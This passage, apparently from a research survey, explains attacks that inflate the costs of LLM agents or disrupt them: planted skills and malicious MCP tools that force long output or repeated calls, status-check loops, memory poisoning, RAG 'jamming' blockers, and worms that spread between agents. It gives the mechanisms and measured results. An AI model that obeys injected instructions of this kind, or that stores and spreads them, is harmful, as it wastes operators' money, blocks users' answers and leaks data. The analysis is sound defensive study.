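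Coding agents are vulnerable too. When the problem was planted in a skill file, a set of reusable instructions for an agent, reasoning grew 4.3 times in Codex running GPT-5.4, 12.7 times in OpenCode running Kimi K2.6, and 2.8 times in Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5. Claude Code's output, however, rose from 2,495 to 10,545 tokens. Kumar and colleagues found that agents wrote extra files to solve the planted problem. All the finished programs passed their tests, so a developer would have had little reason to look for a fault.

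More capable models were not better at resisting the attack. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025. Three tools for detecting prompt injection flagged none of the attacks. Paraphrasing the page before the model read it worked against general-purpose attacks, but attacks tailored to the page still increased reasoning by half, and accuracy fell.

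### The most that one call can cost

No model can think forever if the service limits its output. Liu and colleagues give the number of tokens generated in one call as

min(M, K − L_in, L_stop)

where M is the output cap, K the context window and L_stop the length at which the model would stop by itself. An attacker can increase L_stop but not M. GPT-6 Astra's maximum output is 128,000 tokens, so at list price the output of one call can't cost more than $6.40. If the developer sets M to 4,000, the limit is $0.20.

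A low cap also cuts off legitimate questions that need long reasoning. DeepSeek R1 generated an average of 18,136 tokens for the contest questions and 21,538 for ReasoningBomb's 256-token puzzles. A cap of 16,000 would cut off both a typical attack and a typical contest question, and the developer would pay for 16,000 tokens without getting an answer. A cap of 32,000 would let most of both through. GPT-5 averaged only 2,222 tokens on the contest questions and 6,783 on the puzzles. A cap between those figures would separate the two better, though the hardest contest questions probably need far more tokens than the average.

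A developer who knows what an application is for can choose a token limit more easily. Ana's travel assistant doesn't need to solve contest mathematics, so a few thousand tokens per call should be enough. A general-purpose chatbot needs a limit high enough for the hardest question its users might ask.

ThinkTrap's 1% figure applies to small services that the researchers ran themselves. They sent only limited queries to commercial models and never tested them under load. Forty long answers can overwhelm a machine with four gaming graphics cards, but a large provider can spread them over many servers. An attacker would probably need a great many accounts to slow such a provider noticeably, and the attack would then be more like an ordinary flood of requests. The test conditions are much closer to those of a company that hosts its own model on a few machines.

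A large provider protects an application from some outages, but it still charges for every token. The output cap limits the cost of each call, but one request can require several; booking Ana's hotel, for example, took four calls. An attacker who can't make a call longer may be able to make the assistant start another.

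## Why do chained calls multiply the cost?

An agent rereads its whole history at every step, so each call in a chain reads more than the one before it. In a long chain, doubling the number of calls can nearly quadruple the total input. An attacker can therefore run up a large bill just by making the agent take more steps.

### Adding up a chain

Suppose the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's request take up S tokens. Each call then adds t tokens to the history, made up of the model's tool request and the tool's result. The first call reads S tokens, the second S + t and the third S + 2t. Over n calls, the model reads

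nS + t(1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)) = nS + t × n(n − 1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of calls, n. The second grows roughly with n², because the model rereads the text from the first call n − 1 times, the text from the second call n − 2 times, and so on.

If the first prompt has S = 4,000 tokens and each call adds t = 1,000 tokens to the next prompt, ten calls process 40,000 + 45,000 = 85,000 input tokens. Forty calls process 160,000 + 780,000 = 940,000, so four times as many calls need about eleven times the input. The longest prompt in the 40-call chain is only 43,000 tokens, so a limit on the size of each prompt would have to be very tight to stop this chain.

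The formula also shows why a large tool result does the most harm early in a chain. If the tool requested in the first call returns 20,000 extra tokens, the model reads them in each of the 39 later calls. This adds 780,000 tokens, as many as all the rereading in the original chain. The same result arriving after call 30 adds only 200,000. In Ana's hotel booking, the hotel page took up about 8,000 tokens, but the model read it only twice because the task ended after four calls.

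The context window eventually stops this growth. If each call adds 1,000 tokens, the chain would fill GPT-6 Astra's 1,050,000-token window after about 1,050 calls. By then the model would have read roughly 550 million tokens, which would cost about $5,500 at $10 per million. Most applications would compact the history or stop the agent long before that.

### What prompt caching saves

Prompt caching makes rereading cheaper. In a chain where OpenAI's cache works perfectly, the application pays 1.25 times the input price once for each new piece of text and a tenth of the input price every time the model rereads it. Applying these rates to GPT-6 Astra's list price gives the following input costs for the example:

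| Calls | Total input tokens | Longest prompt | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85,000 | 13,000 | $0.85 | $0.23 |
| 40 | 940,000 | 43,000 | $9.40 | $1.43 |
| 80 | 3,480,000 | 83,000 | $34.80 | $4.43 |

Caching cuts the cost of the 40-call chain by about 85%. It also slows the growth, so going from 10 calls to 40 multiplies the bill by six instead of eleven. But the cost of rereading still grows with the square of the number of calls, though at a tenth of the price, and it already makes up more than half of the discounted bill for the 40-call chain. The early 20,000-token result would add about $1 with caching and $7.80 without it.

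Savings from caching vary widely. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured them in 20 agent sessions with each of two providers. In August 2026, Mistral charged $0.15 per million ordinary input tokens and $0.015 per million cached ones for Mistral Small 4. Groq, which hosts other companies' open models, charged $0.15 and $0.075 for GPT-OSS-120B. Caching reduced the total cost by 50.2% at Mistral but by only 0.9% at Groq, where just 2.0% of the input came from the cache. An operator who budgets for the full discount could greatly underestimate the cost.

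### From M to nM

If each call is capped at M output tokens, an attacker who can make the agent call a tool n times can make it generate up to nM tokens instead of M. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built an attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* that does this while the agent still completes the user's task.

The attacker runs a tool server that the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The server is a modified copy of a legitimate one. The function keeps its name, but the text around it now instructs the agent to include a step number and a long list of numbers in every call. If the agent abbreviates the list, the server requests it again; otherwise, it reports progress and requests the next step. The server returns the correct result only after the last step.

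Most of the output is therefore tool requests, which the user may never see. Zhou and colleagues used an automated search to find wording that works. The search makes one small edit at a time, tests it on a few tasks and focuses on the most promising versions.

The experiments used six models: Qwen-3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B, a 70B Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further, Mistral Large, Seed-32B and GLM-4.5-Air. The developers of at least Qwen and GLM have since released newer versions. The tasks were queries that each needed one tool, 261 from ToolBench and 203 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), both benchmarks of tool use.

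The output cap was 16,384 tokens per call, and the attack aimed for six tool calls, so the maximum total output, nM, was about 98,000 tokens. Average output ranged from 57,255 to 90,298 tokens per query and exceeded 60,000 in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The OverThink attack, which works within one call, never averaged more than 13,053 tokens on the same tasks, and repeating it over six calls raised its highest average only to 15,426. The attacker therefore has to increase the output in each call as well as the number of calls.

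The study's best-known result, a 658-fold increase in "per-query cost", comes from Mistral Large on BFCL, where average output rose from 87 to 57,255 tokens. This is a ratio of output tokens, not money, and it is so high largely because the normal answers were so short. Seed-32B produced more tokens under attack on ToolBench, 85,037 per query, but its ratio was the lowest of all at 65.5 because its normal output was 1,298 tokens.

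Counting only output also understates the bill, because each long tool request becomes input for the calls that follow. If an agent wrote the full 16,384 tokens in each of six calls, it would reread about 246,000 tokens (16,384 × 15). At GPT-6 Astra's list prices, the output would cost $4.92 and the rereading up to $2.46 more.

The agents usually still finished their tasks. On ToolBench, the attack succeeded and Llama answered correctly in 96.2% of cases, compared with 98.1% correct answers with the honest server. The drop was larger for the DeepSeek-trained model on BFCL, from 95.4% to 76.3%. Some of that drop may come from cases where the model answered correctly but the attack failed to prolong the chain.

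The attack slowed other users too. Zhou and colleagues ran 25 queries at a time on a server with eight H200 GPUs, alongside a harmless workload. KV cache use peaked at 35–74% of capacity, compared with less than 1% in most normal runs. The harmless workload's speed fell by about half on average, and by 65.9% in the worst case. The same attack can therefore cause denial of wallet for a customer who pays by the token and denial of service for a company that runs its own model.

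All of this took place in a simulator with prewritten tool results. The simulated agents could produce a long list of numbers only by writing it out token by token. An agent with access to a programming language could easily generate the list with code instead.

### Tool results that stay in the history

Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker who controls only the output of a remote tool that the operator has already connected to the agent. The attacker either built the tool or took it over, and needs neither the password to the victim's account nor access to the victim's computer. In the simplest version, the tool returns a plausible partial result with some padding and a suggestion to search again. The agent keeps the result in its history and runs another search.

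In the other five versions, the attacker varies the padding's format, spreads the chain over several tools, starts with small results and enlarges them later, requests long written analyses, or adjusts the padding's size according to whether the agent continues. These variations matter because some models soon give up on an obvious dead end. Llama-3.3-70B stopped within two turns in all nine runs of the simplest attack, but the version that started small kept it going and used far more input.

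In the most extreme of the main study's 243 sessions, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. The sessions included normal ones and covered six model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3, Nemotron and Qwen 3. Most of these models are old, and OpenAI has released several generations since GPT-4o.

That ratio is a poor measure of the harm an attack does. Total input exceeds first-call input in every multi-call session, and the median ratio for normal sessions was between 24 and 55 in five of the six families. A very small first call also inflates the ratio. In the 40-call example above, total input is 235 times the first call's 4,000 tokens. If the first prompt were 100 tokens and the additions stayed the same, the ratio would rise to 7,840, even though total input would fall to 784,000 tokens.

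An attack's effect is clearer when compared with normal sessions on the same model. Based on the study's medians for the simplest attack, Mistral Large's ratio was about 183 times its normal level. GPT-4o-mini's was only three times normal, and Llama's was slightly below normal because the model stopped so soon.

Among the 69 attack sessions for which the study could apply a list price, the median cost was $0.715 and the highest was $3.40. The most expensive of nine normal sessions cost $0.025, but nine is a small sample, and a long legitimate research task could easily cost more. The attack costs are small for one session, but a company that runs thousands of sessions a day through the same compromised tool would notice the total.

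In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues held the number of calls constant, so that attacked and normal sessions each made four tool calls and completed the same kind of workflow. The attack then raised the cost by only 25% at Groq and 31% at Mistral. Padding a short chain is thus a weak attack, at least with the modest padding in this study. The large bills came mostly from sessions that the attacker prolonged.

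### A skill that demands verification

*Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026) tested a similar attack on a complete agent instead of a simulator. The attacker publishes a malicious skill for OpenClaw, whose users can install third-party skills from a public registry with one command. According to the skill's instructions, a data provider requires several rounds of verification. In each round, the agent must send a long sequence of numbers, and a script supplied with the skill checks them before the agent can continue.

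This attack can increase every part of the formula. OpenClaw adds the instructions of every enabled skill to the system prompt, which increases S even when the user asks for something unrelated. The sequences and replies increase t, and the extra rounds increase n.

At the strongest setting, the skill demanded five rounds of 2,000 numbers each. The table compares this with an ordinary request to the same agent, using medians from repeated trials:

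| Model | Normal input tokens | Input tokens under attack | Increase in input | Cost at list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.4 times | $0.019 to $0.286 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.9 times | $0.008 to $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.1 times | $0.187 to $1.011 |

Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic have released newer models. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier version of the study, from March 2026, reported an increase of six to seven times.

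Under attack, Gemini produced only 1,273 tokens of output, far too few to contain five sequences of 2,000 numbers. It started writing the numbers itself, then wrote a short script to generate them instead. DeepSeek used a script almost from the start, and sequence length made little difference to its cost. Scripting defeated the part of the attack that relies on long output, but the agents still had to read their instructions and history in every round.

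These increases are smaller than the 658-fold increase in the simulator, largely because a deployed agent can take shortcuts and its normal requests already use tens of thousands of input tokens, so the same extra work produces a smaller ratio. The baseline here was also an ordinary request to the agent, not necessarily the same task without the malicious skill.

An attack can also run up costs when the model fails to return the expected result. At the strongest setting, Claude filled its context window, compacted the history and then failed, at a list-price cost of $1.01. A study that counted only attacks with correct final answers would have missed this case, even though the victim pays just as much for a failed run.

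The dollar figures are upper limits because they assume full price for cached input, which made up most of the input. For Gemini, 198,223 of the 218,697 tokens came from the cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price, the attacked session would cost about $0.06 instead of $0.29. Normal sessions would get the same discount, so the attack would still multiply the cost by about 11.

### An honest tool that keeps an agent waiting

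An agent can also waste money when every tool returns accurate results. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) covers companies that sell fixed-price subscriptions to business software with a built-in agent. The attacker is a customer, so the company bears the extra cost.

The attacker supplies a tool that reports whether a background job, such as the synchronisation of a staff directory, has finished. They then ask the agent to create a chat channel and to make sure the directory has synchronised before stopping. Neither the tool nor the request contains an instruction to keep checking. But if other people keep updating the directory, the tool always correctly reports that the job is unfinished, and the agent may keep calling it.

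To find out which ingredient causes the loop, Yu and colleagues changed one at a time. They used Qwen3.8-27B with a limit of 40 model turns and report the median number of tool calls:

| Condition | All tool calls | Calls to the status tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original request, busy directory | 4 | 0 |
| Request to confirm synchronisation, no new updates | 5 | 1 |
| Same request, ten updates and then none | 37 | 33 |
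| Same request, continuous updates | 40 | 36 |
| Same request, but the tool checks only the updates present at the first check | 22 | 18 |

With the original request, the agent ignored the status tool. When the directory was quiet, it checked once and stopped. The loop occurred only when the new request, the tool and a busy service were combined, so it is hard to catch by examining any one of them. In the third row, the agent stopped normally once the directory had caught up, so it was following its instructions sensibly but had no reason to decide that it had waited long enough.

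When Yu and colleagues allowed 200 iterations, Qwen went from five tool calls to 200 in all three repetitions, stopping only because it reached the limit. They also tested Nemotron-3-Super, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 (since succeeded by Sonnet 5.5). Across five benchmarks of business tasks, tool use typically rose about tenfold for the four models together and fourfold for Sonnet. On one benchmark, it rose by no more than 73% for any model.

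The highest figure, a 93.88-fold increase, came from Sonnet on the AppWorld benchmark. It counts requests to the simulated apps, which rose from 29 to about 2,700. AppWorld limited the agent to 60 interactions, so the agent must have sent many requests in each one, probably through code it wrote. That many requests would strain the software company's servers more than it would raise the bill for the model.

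Each time an assistant checks a status, the model rereads the whole history, even if the reply is only a few words long. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to wait until the hotel confirms her room, and the hotel's system keeps replying that the booking is pending. The history is about 15,000 tokens long by then. If the assistant checks 36 times and each check adds 200 tokens, it reads another 673,000 tokens, compared with 41,500 for the whole original task. About 80% of that comes from rereading the same 15,000 tokens, and nearly all the rest comes from rereading earlier status checks. Caching would therefore cut the extra cost from $6.73 to about $0.76 at the rates used above.

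Yu and colleagues also found that, in matched tests with Qwen and Sonnet, continuous updates raised total token use to 8.70 times the normal level. When they largely excluded repeated input, the estimate fell to 1.62 times. The increase in a real bill would usually fall between the two, depending on how well the cache works. The study used selected tasks and simulated the background jobs, so it doesn't show how often a real service stays busy long enough to trap an agent.

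### Loops made of plausible steps

*Overthinking Loops in Agents* (Lee, Jang et al., 2026) shows how several simple tools can together form a loop. One tool prompts the agent to analyse its task, the next to validate the analysis, and others to refine, verify and finalise the answer. Each tool's reply contains a recommended next step, and the last tool's recommendation is to start again. No single call looks abnormal, because checking one's work is sensible. The waste is visible only in the sequence of calls, when the agent has made no progress but returns to a tool it has already used.

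The term "structural overthinking" distinguishes this problem from long-winded reasoning within one call. Suppressing words that often precede more reasoning, such as "wait" and "alternatively", did not reliably prevent the loops, because the extra computation came from the number of calls.

These tools were not innocent, however. Lee and colleagues wrote all 14 of them to waste resources, and some demand another call to themselves. They added the tools to two agents that already had normal ones. The first was a general-purpose agent with 100 other tools, on which total tokens rose by up to 14.59 times. The second was Qwen-Code, a coding agent in everyday use, with 44 other tools. On seven programming problems, the average results were:

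| Model in Qwen-Code | Normal tokens | Tokens under attack | Increase in tokens | Increase in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9 times | 2.6 times |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4 times | 27.5 times |
| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4 times | 9.5 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5 times | 7.1 times |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3 times | 10.4 times |

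The researchers allowed up to 1,000 turns per session, so loops could run for a long time. Some runs ended only when they had used up their budget, without producing an answer. The averages also don't show how uneven the damage was. On one problem, GLM-4.6 used 971 times its normal number of tokens.

In more than half of the comparisons on the general-purpose agent, the 14 hostile tools caused at least as much waste when mixed with 100 normal tools as they did alone. Lee and colleagues suggest that calls to the normal tools make the repetition less regular and harder for the model to recognise.

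Unlike the attack by Zhou and colleagues, these loops often ruined the result. Accuracy barely changed for most models on a test of graduate-level science questions, but three models fell below 10% on a programming test. A company that monitors only the quality of answers would probably notice a drop like the one in programming, but miss an attack that left accuracy almost unchanged. Lee and colleagues tested only openly available models, several of which now have newer versions. They left out commercial models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude because the tests might have broken the providers' terms of use.

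Agents can fall into loops even when no tool is hostile. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents with access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system got stuck in endless conversations that consumed resources. They also responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition, which turned short tasks into indefinite ones.

### What each attacker must control

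The five attacks require different kinds of access, and the researchers tested them under different conditions:

| Study | What the attacker must control | Test conditions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | The descriptions and replies of a tool server that the agent uses | Simulated agent | Up to 658 times the output tokens |
| Zhang and colleagues | The replies of a remote tool that the agent already uses | Test agent with real model providers | Up to $3.40 per session, compared with at most $0.025 |
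| Dong and Lu | A skill that the victim installs | Complete OpenClaw agent | 2.7 to 16.4 times the input tokens |
| Yu and colleagues | A customer account, the request and a status tool that the provider accepts | Benchmark tasks with simulated background jobs | From 5 to 200 tool calls in one task |
| Lee and colleagues | Fourteen tools connected to the agent | Two agents with open models | Up to 142.4 times the total tokens |

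A 658-fold rise in output tokens and a 16-fold rise in input tokens could cost the same, so the last column is not a ranking.

The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' study needs the least control, because controlling one tool's replies is enough. But the operator has to connect that tool first, or the attacker has to break into one that is already connected. Lee and colleagues' attacker has a harder task, because the attack used 14 tools. These made up about an eighth of the general-purpose agent's collection and nearly a quarter of Qwen-Code's, so an operator might well ask what they were for.

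A customer can attack a software company through the company's own agent without breaking in. The status tool does what its description promises, which helps it pass inspection. Five industrial scanners flagged none of the 22 tools that Yu and colleagues submitted. But the attack requires that the company let customers add tools and that the service be busy at the right moment. The company also knows which customer's account to close.

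A planted skill or tool is the most plausible route for a deliberate attack. People routinely install both from public registries, and Lee and colleagues point out that MCP packages containing hidden malicious code have already appeared on npm, a widely used software registry. Dong and Lu's test is the best guide to the effect of such an attack because it came closest to ordinary use. It found costs of roughly 3 to 15 times the normal level at list prices, which is far below the headline figures of hundreds of times but still enough to exhaust a budget set for normal use.

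It is less clear why an attacker would want to run up a bill. An attacker who can persuade a victim to install a skill with its own code could often steal data or passwords instead, and the money wasted on tokens goes to the model provider. One possible motive is to sabotage a competitor. The endless status check can also happen by accident, when a legitimate tool and a reasonable request are combined with a job that never finishes.

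## What changes when memory and chained calls are combined?

Memory lets one hostile text affect many sessions, and chained calls let it affect more steps in each one. A long chain also reads more outside content, any of which may end up in memory, and it fills the context window sooner, which can trigger compaction while hostile text is still in the history. Some of the simplest attacks on stored text, however, use very little computing power because they make the assistant stop answering.

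### Denial of service by refusal

In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page or document could make ChatGPT refuse all of a user's later questions. His Embrace The Red blog post *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* describes how planted text made ChatGPT call its memory tool and store a false memory that the user preferred to receive a maintenance notice in answer to every question. ChatGPT then gave that notice in every new chat until the user deleted the memory or turned the memory feature off. An icon showed that the memory had changed, but a user who missed it would have had little reason to suspect the source.

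A one-line refusal takes less computing than an ordinary answer, so this form of denial of service lowers the operator's bill. Rate limits, output caps and spending alarms would not detect it.

OpenAI called such attacks a "model safety issue", not a security issue. In 2024 it did patch a related attack that made ChatGPT send a user's data to an outside server, but Rehberger told Futurism that a website could still make ChatGPT store memories. *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, an advisory from the security firm Tenable, describes another way to inject memories. ChatGPT used a separate model without access to memories to read web pages, but hostile comments on a page could make that model pass instructions back to ChatGPT. OpenAI had not deployed a fix when the advisory came out.

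In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a shared file planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT carried them out before answering each later question. The attack stole data rather than blocking answers. This attack and the 2026 tests, in which ChatGPT stored 24 of 25 selected false memories, show that outsiders could still write to memory after Rehberger's demonstration. They do not show whether a current model would obey the maintenance memory.

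Document collections have a similar weakness. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection and gives the model the closest matches along with the user's question. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, made such systems refuse to answer by adding one "blocker" document, an attack they call jamming. The document d has two parts:

d = d_r ∥ d_j

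The first part, d_r, is the question the attacker wants to block, which makes the search return the document. The second part, d_j, causes the refusal. It starts as 50 exclamation marks, and a program changes one token at a time. In each round, the program tries 32 replacements, asks the system the question with each one, and keeps the version whose answer most resembles a refusal. The program needed 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 questions, for each blocker.

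The systems retrieved the blocker document for its own question more than 97% of the time and never for another question. Depending on the model and the collection, it stopped 28–73% of the answers the systems gave without it. A plain instruction to ignore the other documents stopped up to 90%, but it works only on models that follow instructions in retrieved text. A hotel might use a blocker to keep complaints about noise out of an assistant's answers. A refusal attracts less suspicion than a wrong answer because it gives the user no false claim to check.

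Those results come from six small open models. Blockers made for those models stopped at most 13% of answers on eight larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the search targeted a model directly, it blocked answers to three of ten questions on GPT-4o-mini, one of ten on GPT-4o and three of ten on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ten questions are too few for a reliable rate, and all three models now have successors.

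Jamming depends on how each system retrieves documents and how readily its model refuses, so no single patch can fix it. A filter for unnatural text easily detects the optimised blockers because they are gibberish, and rewording the user's question cut their success rate to 16% or less. Blockers written as plain instructions read naturally and would pass such a filter. Extra caution can make a model more vulnerable. Llama 2 7B was the most vulnerable model Shafran and colleagues tested, though one benchmark ranked it as the most trustworthy of the three 7B models they compared.

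### A simple exposure model

The earlier calculation for repeated attacks also applies to storage. If n = 20 hostile items reach an assistant and each has a probability w = 5% of entering its memory, the chance that it stores at least one is again about 64%. Chained calls increase n. Ana's assistant read one email and one web page to book her hotel, so ten such tasks would expose it to 20 pieces of outside text, though few will normally be hostile.

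Suppose a stored item has a 30% chance of affecting each session where its subject comes up. Over ten such sessions, it would affect an expected 0.3 × 10 = 3 sessions, while an injection confined to one session can affect at most one.

The 20 items leave an average of one entry in memory (20 × 0.05), so the expected number of effects from the whole campaign is also three. If each effect costs the operator an extra amount c, the expected bill is

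n × w × a × s × c

where a is the chance that a stored item acts in a relevant session and s is the number of those sessions. Suppose the entry says that Ana always wants her assistant to wait for the hotel's confirmation. In the earlier example, 36 status checks added $6.73 to a booking, or about $0.76 with caching. Three such bookings would cost an extra $20 or $2.30. Memory determines how often the operator pays, and the length of the chain determines how much. Because the input in a long chain grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, a looser limit on calls can raise c steeply.

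The 64% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, but an assistant tends to treat similar emails alike. This lowers the chance that it stores any of them below 64%, although the average number stored is still one. If all 20 attempts succeed or fail together, the chance is only 5%.

Effects in later sessions also cluster. A memory entry may be relevant to Ana's work and affect most of her sessions, or it may affect none. The average is still three affected sessions, but the chance of at least one falls from 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰) towards 30% as clustering increases.

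The average changes only when one event alters the odds of the next. An attacker who learns from failed emails can raise the write rate, and an effect in one session may leave new hostile entries that make further effects more likely. But newer memories compete with the hostile entry, and Ana may notice an odd booking and delete it. The simple model therefore tends to overstate the chance that an attack has any effect, but it can understate the total damage once one succeeds.

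### What builds up over many sessions

Yang and colleagues built the MemoryDojo benchmark to follow one hostile passage through a series of sessions. The memory after session t is

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

where M_{t−1} is the memory left by the previous session, τ_t is the record of the current one and U is whatever the memory system does to update itself. The record includes the user's request, the agent's tool calls, their results and the final answer. In the main tests, the attacker adds the passage to one tool result in the first session and then does nothing more.

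The original entry can remain in memory and influence the agent repeatedly. If the agent obeys it and sends an email, that email becomes part of τ_t, and U may store it as a new entry. A later session can then retrieve both the instruction and an example of the agent following it, which may make the instruction look like established practice. The benchmark excludes retrieved memories from the record so that old entries are not copied automatically. Without this precaution, a system could accumulate copies faster.

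MemoryDojo has 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks, covering office work, banking, travel and Slack. The attacker's goals include sending $10 to a particular account and recommending a particular hotel. The main tests used GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model older than GPT-6 Astra, on 93 sequences that each covered a single area. Yang and colleagues used a second model to reword the passage for each memory system, based on results from separate practice tasks.

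| Memory system | Runs with a later effect, original text | Runs with a later effect, reworded text | Later tasks with an effect, reworded text | Retrievals of poison that included newer copies, reworded text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 45.7% | 71.0% | 44.0% | 62.8% |
| Graphiti | 24.7% | 30.1% | 9.3% | 37.3% |
| Letta | 16.7% | 50.5% | 46.3% | 53.5% |
| Mem0 | 14.5% | 39.8% | 21.0% | 46.1% |
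| Memora | 38.7% | 66.7% | 29.8% | 52.3% |

Graphiti stored the reworded text every time but retrieved it for only 31% of later tasks. It keeps full session records but returns short facts drawn from them, which often omit the hostile instruction. A-MEM and Memora tend to return fuller text, so they return the hostile instruction more often.

The original text was more likely to work immediately than in any one later task, succeeding in 21–25% of the sessions where the agent first read it and 8–21% of later tasks. But each run had an average of 7.6 later tasks. That works out to between 2.6 and 6.7 later effects for every immediate one, depending on the memory system, so a test that ended with the first session would have missed most of the harm.

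On Letta, the reworded text took effect in 46.3% of later tasks but in only 50.5% of runs. If tasks were independent, it would have taken effect in 71% of even the shortest runs, which had two later tasks. Most of Letta's effects must therefore have come from a group of runs in which the attack worked repeatedly.

In longer runs that mixed all four areas, the attack's effects became rarer over time on four of the five systems. On Letta, the attack continued to affect about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. Letta and HERMES both supply part of their memory in every session, and HERMES was much easier to influence than OpenClaw in the earlier comparison.

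Yang and colleagues then repeated the mixed runs with about 48 harmless conversations already in memory. The attack took effect in at most 5.3% of later tasks. On Letta it never took effect, compared with 37.9% of runs without those conversations. Yang and colleagues suggest that the older memories influenced what Letta promoted to the part of its memory that it always loads.

In Memora's runs, the attack took effect in 5.3% of later tasks, but it took effect at least once in 45.2% of runs, which had about 21 later tasks on average. If the effects had been independent across tasks, about 59% of runs of those lengths would have had at least one. The observed figure was lower because the effects clustered in the same runs.

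### From one agent to the next

Hostile text can also spread when one agent's output becomes another agent's input. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) demonstrated this against email assistants that use retrieval, with an attack they called Morris II after the 1988 internet worm. The hostile email contains text that gets the model to follow instructions to copy the text into outgoing messages and carry out a harmful task, such as including private data. An assistant stores the email, retrieves it while drafting a message and sends the hostile text to someone else's assistant.

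*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes tests of a worm that spreads between assistants, using 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. At that rate, each infected assistant would have to write to more than five uninfected ones, on average, for the worm to keep growing. The controlled tests showed that such a worm is feasible, not that one has spread through public email.

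Many agents now exchange text directly. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined 15 academic trading schemes. Ten pass free text between roles, and four of the released programs write content to data stores without validating it.

*CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a contagious message to stop a group of agents from working. The message makes an agent repeat it to itself and its neighbours. Each blocked agent stays in this loop, producing useless text that the operator pays for, and continues to block others, so the message can eventually spread to every agent reachable from the first.

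With ten agents, the attack blocked 30–79% of them in AutoGen and 36–92% in Camel, two open frameworks for groups of agents. An older attack, which tells agents to repeat an action and to tell others to do the same, blocked 31–52% in AutoGen and 39–64% in Camel. The new attack blocked more agents than the older one on most models, but slightly fewer on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The attack's reach also depended on how the agents were linked. It blocked 92–98% of agents in a star, where one central agent connects all the others and a message needs at most two steps to reach any agent, and 67–75% in randomly connected groups. In a free conversation among six agents, it blocked nearly all of them within 20 turns. A monitoring model intercepted fewer than a quarter of the attacks, probably because repetitive messages contain nothing that looks dangerous. The models tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.0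 Flash, are all now old.

Restarting the agents with empty histories would probably end this attack, but persistent memory can make a restart useless. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies how hostile text survives in one agent's memory. The paper is by a different team from MemoryDojo's and is separate from Radware's attack of nearly the same name.

Some agents keep only their most recent history and discard the oldest text. Planted text can stay in that history by making the agent revisit the attacker's page in every round, which adds a fresh copy. In every test on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, both since succeeded by newer models, the text was still present after 20 unrelated tasks. Ordinary injections disappeared once newer text had filled the history. The repeated visits also lengthen each chain of calls, and the attacker can change the page between visits.

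When the agent retrieves memories by search, the attacker surrounds the instruction with sentences on many subjects so that it matches many different questions. After 300 tasks that exposed the agent to the page, a store of 3,000 entries contained about 240 hostile copies. A search that returned 50 memories included about 23 hostile copies. Torres and colleagues criticised this repetition because a system that removes duplicates would prevent much of it.

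Summarising also reduced the attack's success rate, from about 77% when the agent stored its raw history to 3–15% when it stored lessons or reflections. *Zombie Agents* tested whether the attack persists in one agent, not whether it spreads between agents. But in the paper's example of a company help desk, a page that the agent reads for one employee affects another employee's request days later, because both requests use the same memory.

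*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that persists in an agent and spreads to others. The attack gets an OpenClaw agent to copy hostile instructions into a configuration file that the agent loads in every session. The agent follows the instructions at each start and passes them to other agents in shared channels. One of the three harmful tasks tested consumes processing power, memory and model tokens, so an infected agent could waste money every time it starts while also infecting others.

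The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models, and it spread through as many as five agents in succession. When it was delivered inside a malicious skill, it succeeded in 82% of trials. It was weaker when agents had to copy the instructions themselves, because models tend to paraphrase them. All trials ran on an isolated network. OpenClaw's sandbox, which restricts what an agent can do on its computer, stopped the attack completely.

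### One email, five assistants

The effect of one hostile email on Ana's office depends on how much her employer has built around the model. This comparison assumes that the model fails to resist the email, and each version keeps the features of the one above it.

| Version | What the email can reach | How long it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless: Ana pastes the email into a chat | The answers in that chat | Until she closes the chat |
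| With retrieval: the assistant can search her mailbox | Any answer for which the search returns the email | Until someone removes the email from the search index |
| With memory: the assistant stores what it learns | Later answers on related subjects, or every answer if it always loads the entry | Until someone deletes the entry and any copies, even if the email is gone |
| With tools: the assistant can send email and make bookings | Her files, contacts and budget, within the permissions she has granted | As long as the memory lasts, although the loss of a leaked invoice is permanent |
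| With several agents: assistants exchange messages and share a store | Colleagues' sessions, permissions and budgets | Until every affected agent and store is clean |

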